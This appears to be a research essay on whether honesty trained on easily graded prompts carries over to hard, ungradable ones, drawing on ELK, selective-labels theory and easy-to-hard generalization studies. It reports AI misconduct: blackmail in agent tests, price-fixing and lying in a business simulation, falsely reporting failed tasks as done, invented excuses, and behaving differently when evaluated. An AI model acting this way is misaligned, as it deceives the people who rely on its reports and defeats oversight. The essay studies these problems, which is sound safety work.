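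Premise 4 claims that people catch dishonesty less often on these prompts and that dishonesty is more likely there. The first claim almost follows from calling the prompts hard to check, since the reader of an answer rarely has better means of checking it than the training judge had. The second claim needs evidence. Bowkis and colleagues offer one reason to expect something similar for mistakes in AI research. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those they miss. But this pressure applies only to prompts used in training. If the developer drops the kidney question, training does not reward a persuasive bluff on it, and the model would have to learn the habit of bluffing from other prompts with imperfect judges.

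A simpler reason is that models fail more often at hard tasks and so have more failures to hide. Counting only hidden failures as dishonesty,

$$P(\text{dishonest}) = P(\text{fails}) \times P(\text{hides it} \mid \text{fails})$$

Suppose a model hides a third of its failures on both easy and hard tasks. If it fails on 3% of easy prompts and 60% of hard ones, it is dishonest on 1% of the easy prompts and 20% of the hard ones. Its rate of dishonesty is twenty times higher on the hard prompts, although it is just as likely to hide a failure on either kind. A high rate of dishonesty on hard tasks therefore doesn't by itself show that honesty failed to carry over from easy ones.

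Premise 5 is nearly true by definition when the question is whether answers are correct. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, suggested that developers could train on examples they are confident about and rely on the model to generalize. They added that, by definition, it would be difficult to know whether this had worked where nobody can measure the result. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about research tasks.

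The experiments by Clymer and colleagues also show that a reward model can score well on a new subject without having fully learned to judge whether answers follow instructions. They trained a reward model, built on the early open model LLaMA-30B, to judge answers to programming instructions, and it then picked the better answer to questions about US history 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But when a prompt mentioned a reward such as $100 for disobeying, reward models trained on ordinary examples often preferred the disobedient answer. They had partly learned to favour text that resembles what people write on the internet. Ordinary test questions could not reveal this, because on those questions the answer that follows the instructions is usually also the one that looks more like internet text.

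Honesty may be easier to verify than correctness. Someone who cannot judge the kidney recommendation might still find the failed step in a record of the model's work. How much such audits can detect is an empirical question. Carlsmith says one obstacle to training an honest AI is not knowing how to tell whether it is honest.

### Why the missing prompts are not a random sample

A developer who drops prompts because their rewards are unreliable removes a particular kind of prompt, so the model's honesty on the remaining prompts may not be a good estimate of its honesty everywhere. If the developer instead dropped one prompt in ten at random, the other nine would represent it well, and the estimate would be good.

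Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if a judge grants bail, so earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the same problem at a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer approved an applicant whom the AI system would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but when the officer refused someone the system would have approved, there was no repayment record because no loan was made.

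Statisticians distinguish three ways data can be missing, and *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) applies them to lending. To apply them to prompts, let $x$ be a prompt's recorded features, let $y$ be whether the answer is honest, and let $a$ be 1 if someone can observe $y$ and 0 if not.

- Data are missing completely at random if $P(a \mid x,y) = P(a)$. This is dropping prompts by lot.
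- Data are missing at random if $P(a \mid x,y) = P(a \mid x)$. Whether a grade is missing may depend on recorded features, such as the subject, but not on honesty once those features are known.
- Data are missing not at random if whether a grade is missing depends on honesty even after taking those features into account.

If a developer drops every question about disputed medical evidence, going only by its subject, the choice may not depend on whether the answers are honest. Filtering on judgments of the answers themselves does depend on it, because dishonesty affects whether a grader can recognise it. Suppose a step fails while the model is writing a four-page kidney review. If the model reports the failure, a grader can see the admission. If the model hides it, the grader sees four competent-looking pages and cannot tell that anything is missing. The question is the same in both cases,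 but the grade is more likely to be missing when the answer is dishonest. A filter that relies on the grader's confidence can therefore remove dishonest answers more often than honest ones, or keep the dishonest ones with a wrong grade.

The usual correction for missing cases gives extra weight to the observed cases that most resemble them. Kozodoi and colleagues explain the limit of this method in lending. A bank's past borrowers are all people it accepted, so however it weights them, it cannot learn from them about types of applicant it always refused. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) adds that standard corrections often fail in this situation even when the records contain every relevant factor. Similarly, if training contains no disputed medical literature, giving more weight to other prompts cannot add it.

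Banks can also use a model trained on accepted applicants to guess how rejected ones would have behaved. Kozodoi and colleagues found that this improves credit scoring only modestly, partly because the guesses repeat the model's mistakes. Scoring models also look more accurate than they are when a bank tests them on the people it accepted, because those were the applicants it considered least risky. Kozodoi and colleagues found that correcting this overestimate was more useful than guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved.

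To measure this properly, Kozodoi and colleagues used loans that a lender had approved at random. Developers of a language model could similarly draw hard prompts at random and pay specialists to spend days checking each answer. That is possible for the kidney review, but a disputed research question may never get a settled answer, whereas a borrower eventually repays or defaults.

### A worked example

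Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 10,000 answers. People can check 9,000 of them, and 1% of those are dishonest. Of the other 1,000, which they cannot reliably check, 20% are dishonest. Reviewers catch 90% of the dishonest answers in the first group and 10% in the second.

| | Checkable | Not checkable | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Dishonest | 90 | 200 | 290 |
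| Caught | 81 | 20 | 101 |
| Missed | 9 | 180 | 189 |

A developer who measures honesty accurately, but only on checkable answers, finds a dishonesty rate of 1%, while the true rate is 2.9%. About 95% of the missed cases (180 of 189) are in the coverage gap, but 81 of the 101 caught cases come from checkable prompts. Someone studying only the caught cases would therefore conclude that the model is dishonest mostly on easy work.

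Measured progress can be misleading in the same way. If further training halves dishonesty on the checkable prompts and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, but the true rate falls only from 2.9% to 2.45%.

These results depend heavily on the 20% figure, but part of the pattern remains without it. If the model were dishonest 1% of the time everywhere, reviewers would miss 9 of the 10 dishonest answers in the group that people cannot check, and another 9 in the checkable group. Half of the missed cases would then be in a tenth of the answers, purely because people are worse at catching dishonesty there.

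Without any assumption about the 1,000 answers, any number of them could be dishonest, so the overall rate could be anything from 0.9% to 10.9%. D'Amour describes the same kind of range for a lender, who can assume that every unseen loan would have been repaid or that every one would have defaulted. The range is 10 percentage points wide because nobody can check 10% of the answers, and grading more of the checkable ones doesn't narrow it. The developer needs either grades for some of the unchecked answers or a reason to think that the model's behaviour on checkable prompts predicts its behaviour on the rest.

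### What learning theory guarantees

Learning theory offers one such reason, under strict conditions. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) studies classifiers that learn from labelled examples in one setting, the source, and are then used in another, the target. Here the source is the prompts kept in training and the target is the prompts left out. To apply the theory to honesty, we can treat the model as a classifier that decides after each attempt whether there is a failure to report. Its error is the share of attempts on which it decides wrongly. This leaves out most of what a language model does, but it captures whether honesty learned on the source carries over to the target.

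In its simplest form, their result is

$$\varepsilon_T \le \varepsilon_S + d + \ell$$

The error on the missing prompts, $\varepsilon_T$, satisfies $\varepsilon_T \le \varepsilon_S + d + \ell$, where $\varepsilon_S$ is the error on the training prompts, $d$ measures how different the two sets of prompts are, and $\ell$ is the amount by which the correct decision differs between them. For honesty, $\ell$ should be small because the same rule, to report what failed, applies to both sets, so the guarantee depends mainly on $d$.

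$d$ is twice the largest difference between the two sets in how common any possible category of prompt is. If no category differs by more than 5 percentage points, $d$ is at most 0.1. A model with 1% error in training then has at most 11% error on the missing prompts, if $\ell$ is zero. If 80% of the missing prompts are of a kind that never occurs in training, $d$ is at least 1.6, and the limit on the same model's error rises to at least 161%. With no overlap at all, $d$ is 2 and the limit is 201%. Error rates cannot exceed 100%, so the formula gives no guarantee in either of these cases.

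Ben-David and colleagues consider this measure too strict and propose a better one that counts only differences the available classifiers could act on. The new measure can be small even when the two sets share no prompts, as long as classifiers that agree on one set also mostly agree on the other. A large language model is probably too flexible for this to help. It can tell an arithmetic problem from a question about a disputed literature, so it could in principle follow one rule on the first and any other rule on the second. Two such models can therefore agree on every training prompt and disagree on every missing one. In that case the new measure adds 1 to the limit on the error rate, which makes the limit useless again because an error rate can't exceed 1.

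A limit of 201% rules nothing out, so the error could still be zero. Clymer and colleagues recall that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, followed instructions in Spanish and instructions about code remarkably well, although its fine-tuning data contained few of either. The theorem would have guaranteed almost nothing there, because it has to hold for every classifier that fits the training data, including ones that training would be unlikely to produce. Which classifier training produces depends on pretraining and on how the updates work, neither of which is part of the theorem.

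The same theory suggests that even a few hard prompts with trustworthy grades for honesty would help. Ben-David and colleagues also analysed learners that have a few labelled examples from the target. The more weight a learner gives these examples, the less the difference between the two sets matters, though a small sample introduces errors of its own.

### Whether any prompt is really untrained

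One objection to the idea of a coverage gap is that a model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt. An update on a mathematics problem also changes, at least slightly, how the model answers the kidney question, and pretraining has already shaped its behaviour on both. On this view, no prompt is really left out of training, and good rewards on most prompts should be enough.

There is good evidence that dispositions spread in this way. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used reinforcement learning on narrow sets of questions, with graders that rewarded incorrect answers. As training went on, the models became more misaligned in many areas outside those questions. Good behaviour can spread too. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports training on documents that reflect the company's written principles for Claude, on chats that apply those principles to difficult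 questions, and on varied environments. All three helped reduce misbehaviour on tests that were not part of the training.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes an experiment that suggests how a developer might use this. Researchers first trained a model on invented documents describing a kind of AI with a set of bad traits. They then trained the model to show only some of those traits, and it acquired the others too. Hubinger hopes the same method could work with good traits, so that a model trained to show the ones easiest to oversee would also acquire those that are harder to oversee.

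Leaving prompts out removes only direct training on them. Training on other prompts still affects how the model responds to the omitted ones, because the same parameters are used for both, and its behaviour on them may be good. But shared parameters don't determine which disposition spreads, or how far. If some of the rewards favour apparent success, a habit of seeking apparent success can spread just as honesty can. The result also depends on the model's starting point. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, versions of a model trained only to be helpful became substantially more misaligned than versions that had also had safety training.

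Anthropic's experience with its Claude 4 models shows that sharing parameters is sometimes not enough for training on one kind of task to carry over to another. The models sometimes misbehaved seriously in tests where they acted as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks. Anthropic considered whether its training had rewarded the misbehaviour or whether the behaviour had carried over from another part of training, and now thinks a gap in the training data was largely responsible. The data meant to make the models helpful, honest and harmless was overwhelmingly ordinary chat data with no tool use by agents, so the models didn't learn how to behave in the agent tests and fell back on tendencies from pretraining.

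In this real case, the prompts were missing from training, and the shared parameters did not prevent the misbehaviour. It differs from the kidney case in two ways. Anthropic attributes it to relying on chat data that had been sufficient for earlier models, and does not suggest that agent tasks were too hard to grade. The misbehaviour, such as blackmail, was also easy to recognise once someone tested for it, so the company could find the gap and add training to close it.

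## Several dispositions that look like honesty on easy tasks

Anthropic could recognise blackmail as soon as a test brought it out. A failed step that a model has left out of a kidney review is much harder to spot, so a developer has to guess how the model behaves there from how it behaves on prompts with reliable rewards. The guess is difficult because several dispositions can produce the same answers on those prompts:

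- Plain honesty: the model says what it believes, including that it has failed.
- Judge-pleasing: the model says whatever the judge would accept.
- Check-dependent honesty: the model is honest when a check is likely, and otherwise gives whichever answer looks best.
- Habitual honesty: the model truthfully gives its answer because it usually has one. It has had no practice at admitting failure, so what it does after failing is a matter of chance.

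Real models may mix these dispositions, but the pure versions show which prompts could distinguish them. In the table, "solved" means the model found a good answer, and "failed" means it did not and could have noticed the failure.

| Disposition | Checkable, solved | Checkable, failed | Uncheckable, solved | Uncheckable, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain honesty | Gives its answer | Admits failure | Gives its answer | Admits failure |
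| Judge-pleasing | Gives its answer | Admits failure, if the judge prefers that to a wrong answer | Gives the answer the judge expects, which may not be its own | Bluffs, if the judge prefers a bluff |
| Check-dependent honesty | Gives its answer | Admits failure | Gives its answer | Bluffs |
| Habitual honesty | Gives its answer | Unpredictable, may write its usual confident answer | Gives its answer | Unpredictable, may write its usual confident answer |

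A developer who keeps only reliably graded prompts trains on the two checkable columns. When the model has solved a checkable problem, all four dispositions give the same answer and earn the same reward, and adding more such problems does not change this.

Checkable failures can distinguish habitual honesty from the other three dispositions, but only if admitting failure earns more reward than a wrong answer. If the judge scores only correctness, an admission earns no reward and the model gets no practice at it. If the judge does reward admissions, training turns habitual honesty into one of the other three, which still behave identically when the failure can be checked. Plain honesty and check-dependent honesty differ only when the model has failed at something nobody can check, as it did with the kidney review.

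### The vault and the diamond

The best-known version of this problem comes from Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written at the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that Paul Christiano founded. They imagine an AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond:

1. A predictor receives a camera recording and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next.
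2. The system searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people.
3. Some plans lead to a video of a safe diamond because someone has tampered with the camera. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere inside itself.
4. The developers therefore train another component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

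People cannot label the cases in which tampering would fool them, so the obvious method is to train the reporter only where people are sure of the answer and hope that it stays honest elsewhere. This is the same choice as leaving out prompts with unreliable rewards.

Two different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has represented into human language, while a "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. They give the same answers to every training question, because the person is right about all of them. When a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the simulator answers that it is safe.

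The human simulator is the purest form of judge-pleasing. If asked whether the kidney studies fitted on one scale, a translator would report that the attempt had failed, while a simulator would report what a specialist would conclude from reading the four pages.

Simulating a smarter person does not solve the problem. The related post *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* considers an idealised human who draws perfect inferences from the available observations. A reporter that copied this person would avoid ordinary mistakes, but it still could not report a theft that left no trace in those observations.

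### Proposed remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test remedies by playing a game. One player proposes a way to train the reporter, and the other describes a possible situation in which that training would still produce a bad one. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a contest that drew 197 more proposals in early 2022 and paid out $274,000. The last two remedies in this table come from the contest:

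| Remedy | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| A person operates the vault, tries to fool observers, then labels what happened | The labels cover tricks that an observer would miss | The reporter simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could invent |
| AI assistants help people understand more before they label | People can label harder cases correctly | The predictor may know things that would cost far more to teach to people |
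| Penalise complicated reporters | A simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning | Translating a huge, unfamiliar predictor may be more complicated still |
| Penalise slow reporters | Looking up a fact should take less work than simulating a person | Simulating a person may be cheap on the training questions |
| Penalise inconsistency between similar situations | A simulator reports tampering only when it is visible | The reporter learns to look consistent on the checks people can apply |
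| Reward answers that vary with hidden facts | A simulator gives one answer whenever the video is the same | The reporter varies its answers at random |
| Reward answers that help another AI do a task | True information is useful | The reporter hides a code in its choice of words |

Another remedy is to penalise reporters that wait for later results in the predictor's computation. The predictor must compute what happens to the diamond before it computes what the camera will show, so the penalty should hurt the simulator, which needs the video. This can fail if a thief first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever notice. After the tampering, it is already settled that viewers will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it will be. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either fact will answer "safe" and be wrong whenever the theft goes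 ahead.

The rules reject a remedy if it fails in a single plausible case, so these counterexamples show that no remedy in the table is guaranteed to work, not that training usually produces simulators. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that some method could work even in the worst case. Each remedy also makes a bad reporter's task somewhat harder, which could be enough in practice.

### Whether honesty is the simplest thing to learn

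When two dispositions earn the same reward, the one a model learns depends on which is easier to learn. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano gives the hopeful argument that a model that already has beliefs may need only a simple rule for putting them into words, and that this rule would work on easy and hard questions alike. Christiano's impression was that many optimistic machine-learning researchers expected something like this.

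The opposing argument is that a capable model also contains a great deal of information about people. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Christiano illustrates this with made-up numbers. In his example, specifying a model's knowledge of the world takes a trillion bits, and translating that knowledge into language takes another 10,000. Predicting what a human labeller would write takes only 1,000 because it can reuse the knowledge of people already in the model, so it is simpler than translation by 9,000 bits.

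Christiano proposes removing that advantage in three steps:

1. The developer gives the model two outputs, one for the honest answer and one for the predicted human answer, and requires them to agree on a set of clean labels. The honest output then supplies information about how people use words, so the model can spend fewer bits on describing people. In the example, the two outputs cost 11,000 bits and the agreement saves 10,000. The net cost is 1,000, the same as for predicting the labeller alone.
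2. To break the tie, the developer adds questions that people get wrong when they answer quickly, with correct labels from a slower and more thorough process.
3. The developer penalises an answer only when the judges are confident that another is better.

Christiano called this work in progress and expected few of the details to last. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up by a collaborator, identifies many problems and patches some of them. The last step resembles the filters that drop unreliable prompts. But choosing between honesty and the dispositions that resemble it on easy tasks requires hard questions with expensive, trustworthy labels, and a developer who simply drops hard questions has no such questions.

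Mistakes in the labels also matter. A human simulator reproduces the mistakes that labellers predictably make, and an honest model does not, so each one favours the simulator. Suppose 1% of labels are wrong in ways that a simulator can predict exactly and an honest model cannot. The simulator then gains, on average per label,

$$-0.01\log_2 0.01 - 0.99\log_2 0.99 \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}$$

Even if honesty started out 9,000 bits simpler, the simulator would catch up after about 110,000 labels. Dropping prompts with unreliable rewards reduces this pressure toward the simulator, which is a good reason to drop them. But it also removes the prompts on which an honest model and a simulator would answer differently, so training doesn't favor honesty either.

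Nobody has measured how hard honesty and simulation each are for a real language model. Such a model gets most of its knowledge from human writing, so putting that knowledge into words may be easy, but it also learns from that writing how people judge answers. The simplest rule may be a third one, "write the best answer you have", which describes habitual honesty. It requires no model of the judge and no procedure for noticing failure.

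### What human text and a trained character contribute

Pretraining may favor honesty. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), Christiano considers a model that has learned English and French and now has to answer questions in English about French sentences. Its training text contains honest explanations of French but hardly any convincing fake ones, so honesty may be easier to learn. Christiano expects this advantage to disappear on tasks that no human can do, since no one has written honest answers to them. The kidney question is an intermediate case. The model has read many medical reviews, but published reviews probably describe conclusions much more often than failed attempts.

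A related reason for optimism is that a model may learn a whole character instead of a separate rule for each kind of prompt. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one, the assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Truthful answers about arithmetic and code make it more likely that the assistant is an honest character, and an honest character would also admit that the kidney studies did not fit together.

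On this view, rewarding even a small lie in training can affect honesty elsewhere. Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its instructions confidential. The model could decline to reveal them or falsely claim not to know them. Both responses keep the instructions secret, but Marks and colleagues predict that rewarding the false claim would make the assistant more willing to lie in general.

Rewarding wrong answers on narrow topics can cause misbehaviour elsewhere. This finding and other existing evidence support the idea that training selects characters, but they don't show which character easy prompts select. Human writing is full of people who tell the truth about things anyone can look up but exaggerate when no one can check. It also contains competent people who have rarely had to report a failure. All of them would answer an arithmetic problem correctly, so correct answers do little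 to distinguish them from an honest person.

In practice, training a model to have an honest character has also not always prevented dishonesty. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. The model fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations, although its developer had trained it to be honest. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the assistant character explains. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt writes that character training and similar methods had not stopped the Claude models of early 2026 from overselling.

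Greater capability could help or hurt. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger argues that some characters earn high rewards only once a model is capable enough to play them well. A weak model would imitate a skilled deceiver badly, and training would select against the attempt, but a stronger model might do it well enough to earn the reward. As a defence, Hubinger proposes making the good character easy for training to find and hard to leave, by explaining it clearly to the model and keeping every reward consistent with it.

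### When a model can tell that a check is likely

Check-dependent honesty requires the model to distinguish prompts that someone can check from prompts that no one can. This is often easy, because a request for a number in a box or for code that must pass tests looks very different from a request to weigh a disputed literature. The model only has to recognize which kinds of answer have been graded effectively, not whether it is in training.

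Whether training would teach the model to use this distinction depends on the rewards. Suppose a judge catches a bluff with probability $p$. A bluff earns 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not, while an honest admission earns $h$. Bluffing pays better on average when

$$1-p > h$$

With $h = 0.3$, a bluff earns 0.05 on average if the judge catches 95% of bluffs, so the model earns more by admitting failure. If the judge catches only 10%, a bluff earns 0.9 on average.

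If all the prompts in training resemble the first kind, admitting failure always gets more reward, and the model gains nothing by learning an exception for prompts that are hard to check. Good filtering therefore makes check-dependent honesty less likely. But a few prompts of the second kind can easily slip through, because a filter based on the judge's confidence keeps prompts on which the judge is confidently wrong. If they do, the model gets more reward by telling the two kinds apart.

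Models can learn to behave differently when they are being checked. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model, Llama Nemotron, on documents describing it as adding type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) only when it is being evaluated. The model then added them when the researchers told it that it was under evaluation, or when it could infer this. But the researchers taught it this rule deliberately, and the rule concerned a harmless coding style. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often ordinary training makes a model's honesty depend on whether it is being checked.

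### Honest habits without practice at failure

A model with habitual honesty has learned to finish with a clear answer, and on easy prompts a clear answer is usually also an honest one. This isn't scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues define as the covert, strategic pursuit of a hidden objective, because the model has no such objective and doesn't estimate its chances of getting caught. Judge-pleasing needn't involve scheming either. Christiano points out that a model could tend to tell people what they want to hear without any long-term plan.

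In pressure tests drawn partly from MASK, Anthropic found that a model can know the answer to an easy question and still not be honest about it. Truthful answers to easy questions are therefore weak evidence of a general commitment to the truth if the model had no incentive to say otherwise.

A habit can also override what a model has worked out. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model confirmed the sum in its reasoning, but began its answer with "No" and corrected itself in the next sentence. They attribute this to a strong bias toward answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about basic arithmetic. The model had no reason to deceive anyone. If a habit of ending with a confident recommendation worked the same way, a model could give one in the kidney review despite a failed step, with no one there to point out the mistake.

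Some of Greenblatt's experiences fit this explanation. In one, a model ran a script to set up new computers and reported the task as done, even though the script had printed errors showing that it had failed. Greenblatt discovered the problem when trying to use the machines, and the model turned out to have known about the errors. A model that was honest whenever a check was likely should have reported this failure, because the user was bound to find it. Greenblatt also almost never saw a model volunteer that it might have done a poor job.

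A lack of practice at admitting failure doesn't alone explain other observations in the same post. Models made up excuses when an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, but responded much better when a human user merely hinted at it, which suggests that their behaviour depended on who was judging. Some also falsely claimed to have completed a checklist because Greenblatt's setup required that statement before they could stop. Greenblatt suspects a mix of learned tendencies, mostly caused by poor grading, but the evidence isn't enough to separate them further.

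There is still a strong reason to expect habitual honesty, because removing prompts with unreliable rewards does not prevent it. Removing them can reduce the advantage that judge-pleasing and check-dependent honesty gain when training rewards some bluffs. But habitual honesty can develop even when every grade is correct, as long as answers are graded only for correctness.

This disposition is also the easiest to detect and correct. A developer can give the model checkable problems that it cannot solve, see whether it admits this, and reward it when it does. Similar training shows some promise. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on general examples of non-deceptive behaviour was among the best methods they tested. But a model that passes the developer's test could still be honest only when a check is likely, because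 the test includes only failures that the developer can check.

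## Whether skill and judgment learned on easy problems carry over to hard ones

A developer who drops hard-to-check prompts relies on easy-to-hard generalization, in which what a model learns on easy, reliably graded tasks carries over to harder ones. Much of the research on this measures skill (whether the model gets hard problems right) or judgment (whether it can tell right answers from wrong ones). Both affect honesty but are distinct from it. When a model lacks the skill for a task, honesty requires it to report that it failed, which it can do only if its judgment is good enough to notice the failure.

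### An optimistic result from 2024

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) studied how well a model would answer hard questions if people could label only easy ones. Their questions covered school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, arithmetic word problems and general knowledge. They sorted these by seven measures of hardness: school grade, expert rating, kind of thinking required, question length, answer length, number of reasoning steps, and how hard it was for weaker models to learn the answer.

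They then tested a model on hard questions after giving it easy examples, hard examples or none. They supplied the examples in three ways. They put eight or ten of them in the prompt, trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity, or fine-tuned a small set of added parameters. If $E$, $H$ and $U$ are the model's accuracy on hard questions after easy training, hard training and no training, the share of the gap that easy training recovers is

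$$\frac{E-U}{H-U}$$

If a model scores 50% on hard problems without training, 60% after training on hard problems and 58% after training on easy ones, then easy training achieves 80% of the improvement that hard training does. For Llama-2 70B, the main model tested, this share was usually between 70% and 100%.

Training on easy examples could even beat training on hard ones when the labels contained mistakes. In one test, Hase and colleagues made the hard labels wrong twice as often as the easy labels. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, models trained on easy examples did better on hard questions. This supports leaving out prompts with unreliable grades when the goal is to teach skill.

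Because ten examples cannot teach a model college physics, Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out knowledge the model already has, possibly by activating an internal representation of truthfulness that works the same way at every level of difficulty. They also tried trivially simple examples in the right format. The results still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so the model was learning more than how to lay out an answer. If this explanation is right, a few easy examples might be enough to make a model say what it believes on hard questions too.

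The effect weakened as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science and mathematics questions, examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74% of the gap and examples from third-grade science recovered 57%. The gain in percentage points depends on the size of the gap, so recovering 80% could mean a gain of eight points or less than one.

### Training at ten levels of difficulty

A split into "easy" and "hard" hides how far apart the questions are. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used ten levels instead. They took six sets of test questions, covering science, mathematics, reasoning and professional knowledge, and collected the results of between 4,354 and 5,870 language models on each set from a public leaderboard. To turn those results into difficulty scores they used the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

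$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is 2 above the difficulty, the chance is 88%, and if it is 2 below, the chance is 12%. The researchers estimated all the abilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that best fit all the right and wrong answers.

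They then sorted each set of questions by difficulty and split it into ten bins of equal size. They fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine, then compared each result with that of the same model before this fine-tuning.

Training helped most on bins of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank with distance, and at large distances accuracy sometimes fell below its starting level. On MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many academic subjects, models trained on the easiest bin did well on nearby easy bins but much worse from about the middle of the range upward. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either. The pattern varied between datasets. On school science questions, training on any bin made almost no difference to accuracy on the others. On grade-school word problems, Qwen models improved moderately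 across bins, while Llama models mostly did not.

These results can be consistent with the earlier ones because the two experiments made different comparisons. Hase and colleagues compared training on easy problems with training on hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues compared training on easy problems with no further training. Easy problems can be nearly as good for training as hard ones even when neither helps much. Kordi and colleagues also started from models that had already been instruction-tuned, which probably left less knowledge for a few examples to draw out. Some of their training sets were tiny. The smallest dataset has 756 questions, split into bins of about 76.

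The amount of training data seems to matter. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated arithmetic problems and set their difficulty exactly by varying the number of operations. After fine-tuning on fairly easy problems, a model improved on easy test problems but got worse on harder ones. After fine-tuning on very hard problems with too little data, it got worse at every level. As the training set grew, the most useful difficulty rose, and stronger models could learn from a wider range. Experiments with real mathematics problems showed the same trend. This would explain why some earlier studies favoured easy data and others hard data. It also means that training only on easy problems can make a model worse at hard ones.

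### Hard for people and hard for models

Kordi and colleagues compared their difficulty scores with measures based on people, such as school grade, question length and the number of reasoning steps. The correlations were mostly weak. The strongest were 0.56, for answer length in competition mathematics, and 0.49, for the number of steps in grade-school word problems. In competition mathematics, the number of steps was almost unrelated to difficulty for models (−0.08). On MMLU-Pro, questions with longer answers were somewhat easier for models (−0.28).

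If a researcher picks "hard" questions by school grade, many of them may be easy for the model. Good results on those questions would then make easy-to-hard generalization look stronger than it is. Kordi and colleagues think this problem affected several earlier studies, including the one by Hase and colleagues.

Developers drop a prompt because the available judges cannot grade it, but in these experiments transfer depended on how hard the question was for models. Two specialists would find it hard to agree on the kidney question, yet for a model it might be no harder than many of the prompts that remain in training. In that case, what the model learned from those prompts could carry over well. The question might also be much harder for the model. The developer cannot use the Rasch formula to find out, because it requires a record of right and wrong answers, which nobody can produce for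 prompts that nobody can grade. None of the human measures in the comparison covers how hard an answer is to check, so that kind of difficulty may relate to model difficulty differently than those measures do.

### What reinforcement learning changes

All the experiments so far taught models by example. Skills learned through reinforcement learning may carry over further. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports experiments that trained models on simple versions of procedures such as planning, then tested them on longer ones. Every method except ordinary fine-tuning improved performance on the hard versions, and the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO did best. But when the same procedure appeared in a different form, transfer was close to zero or negative. A kidney review differs from a checkable mathematics problem in form as well as in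 difficulty, so this last finding may be more relevant.

*The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) supports this caution. Its experiments measured how far improvement spread from a small set of training problems to increasingly distant ones. Reinforcement learning beat ordinary fine-tuning on nearby problems, but on the most distant ones all the methods produced similar, limited gains.

Two other studies ask whether hard problems need to be in the training set at all. Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, used MATH, a collection of competition problems that people have graded from level 1 to level 5. They trained three small models with GRPO, either on levels 1 to 3 or on all five levels, and then tested them on the full range:

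| Model size | Trained on levels 1–3 | Trained on levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 21.5% | 18.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 38.4% | 36.6% |
| 3 billion | 46.9% | 47.0% |

Leaving out the hard problems did no harm, and it helped the two smaller models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did better without them even on level 5 (14.9% against 12.5%). Yadav and colleagues explain that small models rarely solve the hardest problems, so those problems add noise and give the models little to learn from. They expect the pattern to reverse for very large models, which can learn from hard problems.

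In one experiment, *POPE* (2026) trained a model on 256 easy problems mixed with 256 hard ones, to test whether progress on the easy ones would help it solve the hard ones. The mixture sped up early progress, but the share of hard problems that the model could solve at least once in 32 attempts then levelled off lower than when it trained on the hard problems alone. So dropping hard problems may be harmless when a model cannot learn from them yet, but once it can, practice on easy problems is a poor substitute.

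*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent result, which used a different source of feedback. A teacher model scored every token of a student model's answers, and training made a token more likely if the teacher was more likely than the student to write it. With this feedback, the difficulty of the problems hardly mattered. Problems the teacher never solved were as useful as those it always solved, and grade-school problems gave over 80% of the improvement from a broad mathematics collection. When teacher and student came from the same base model, training on mathematics also improved performance in programming and science.

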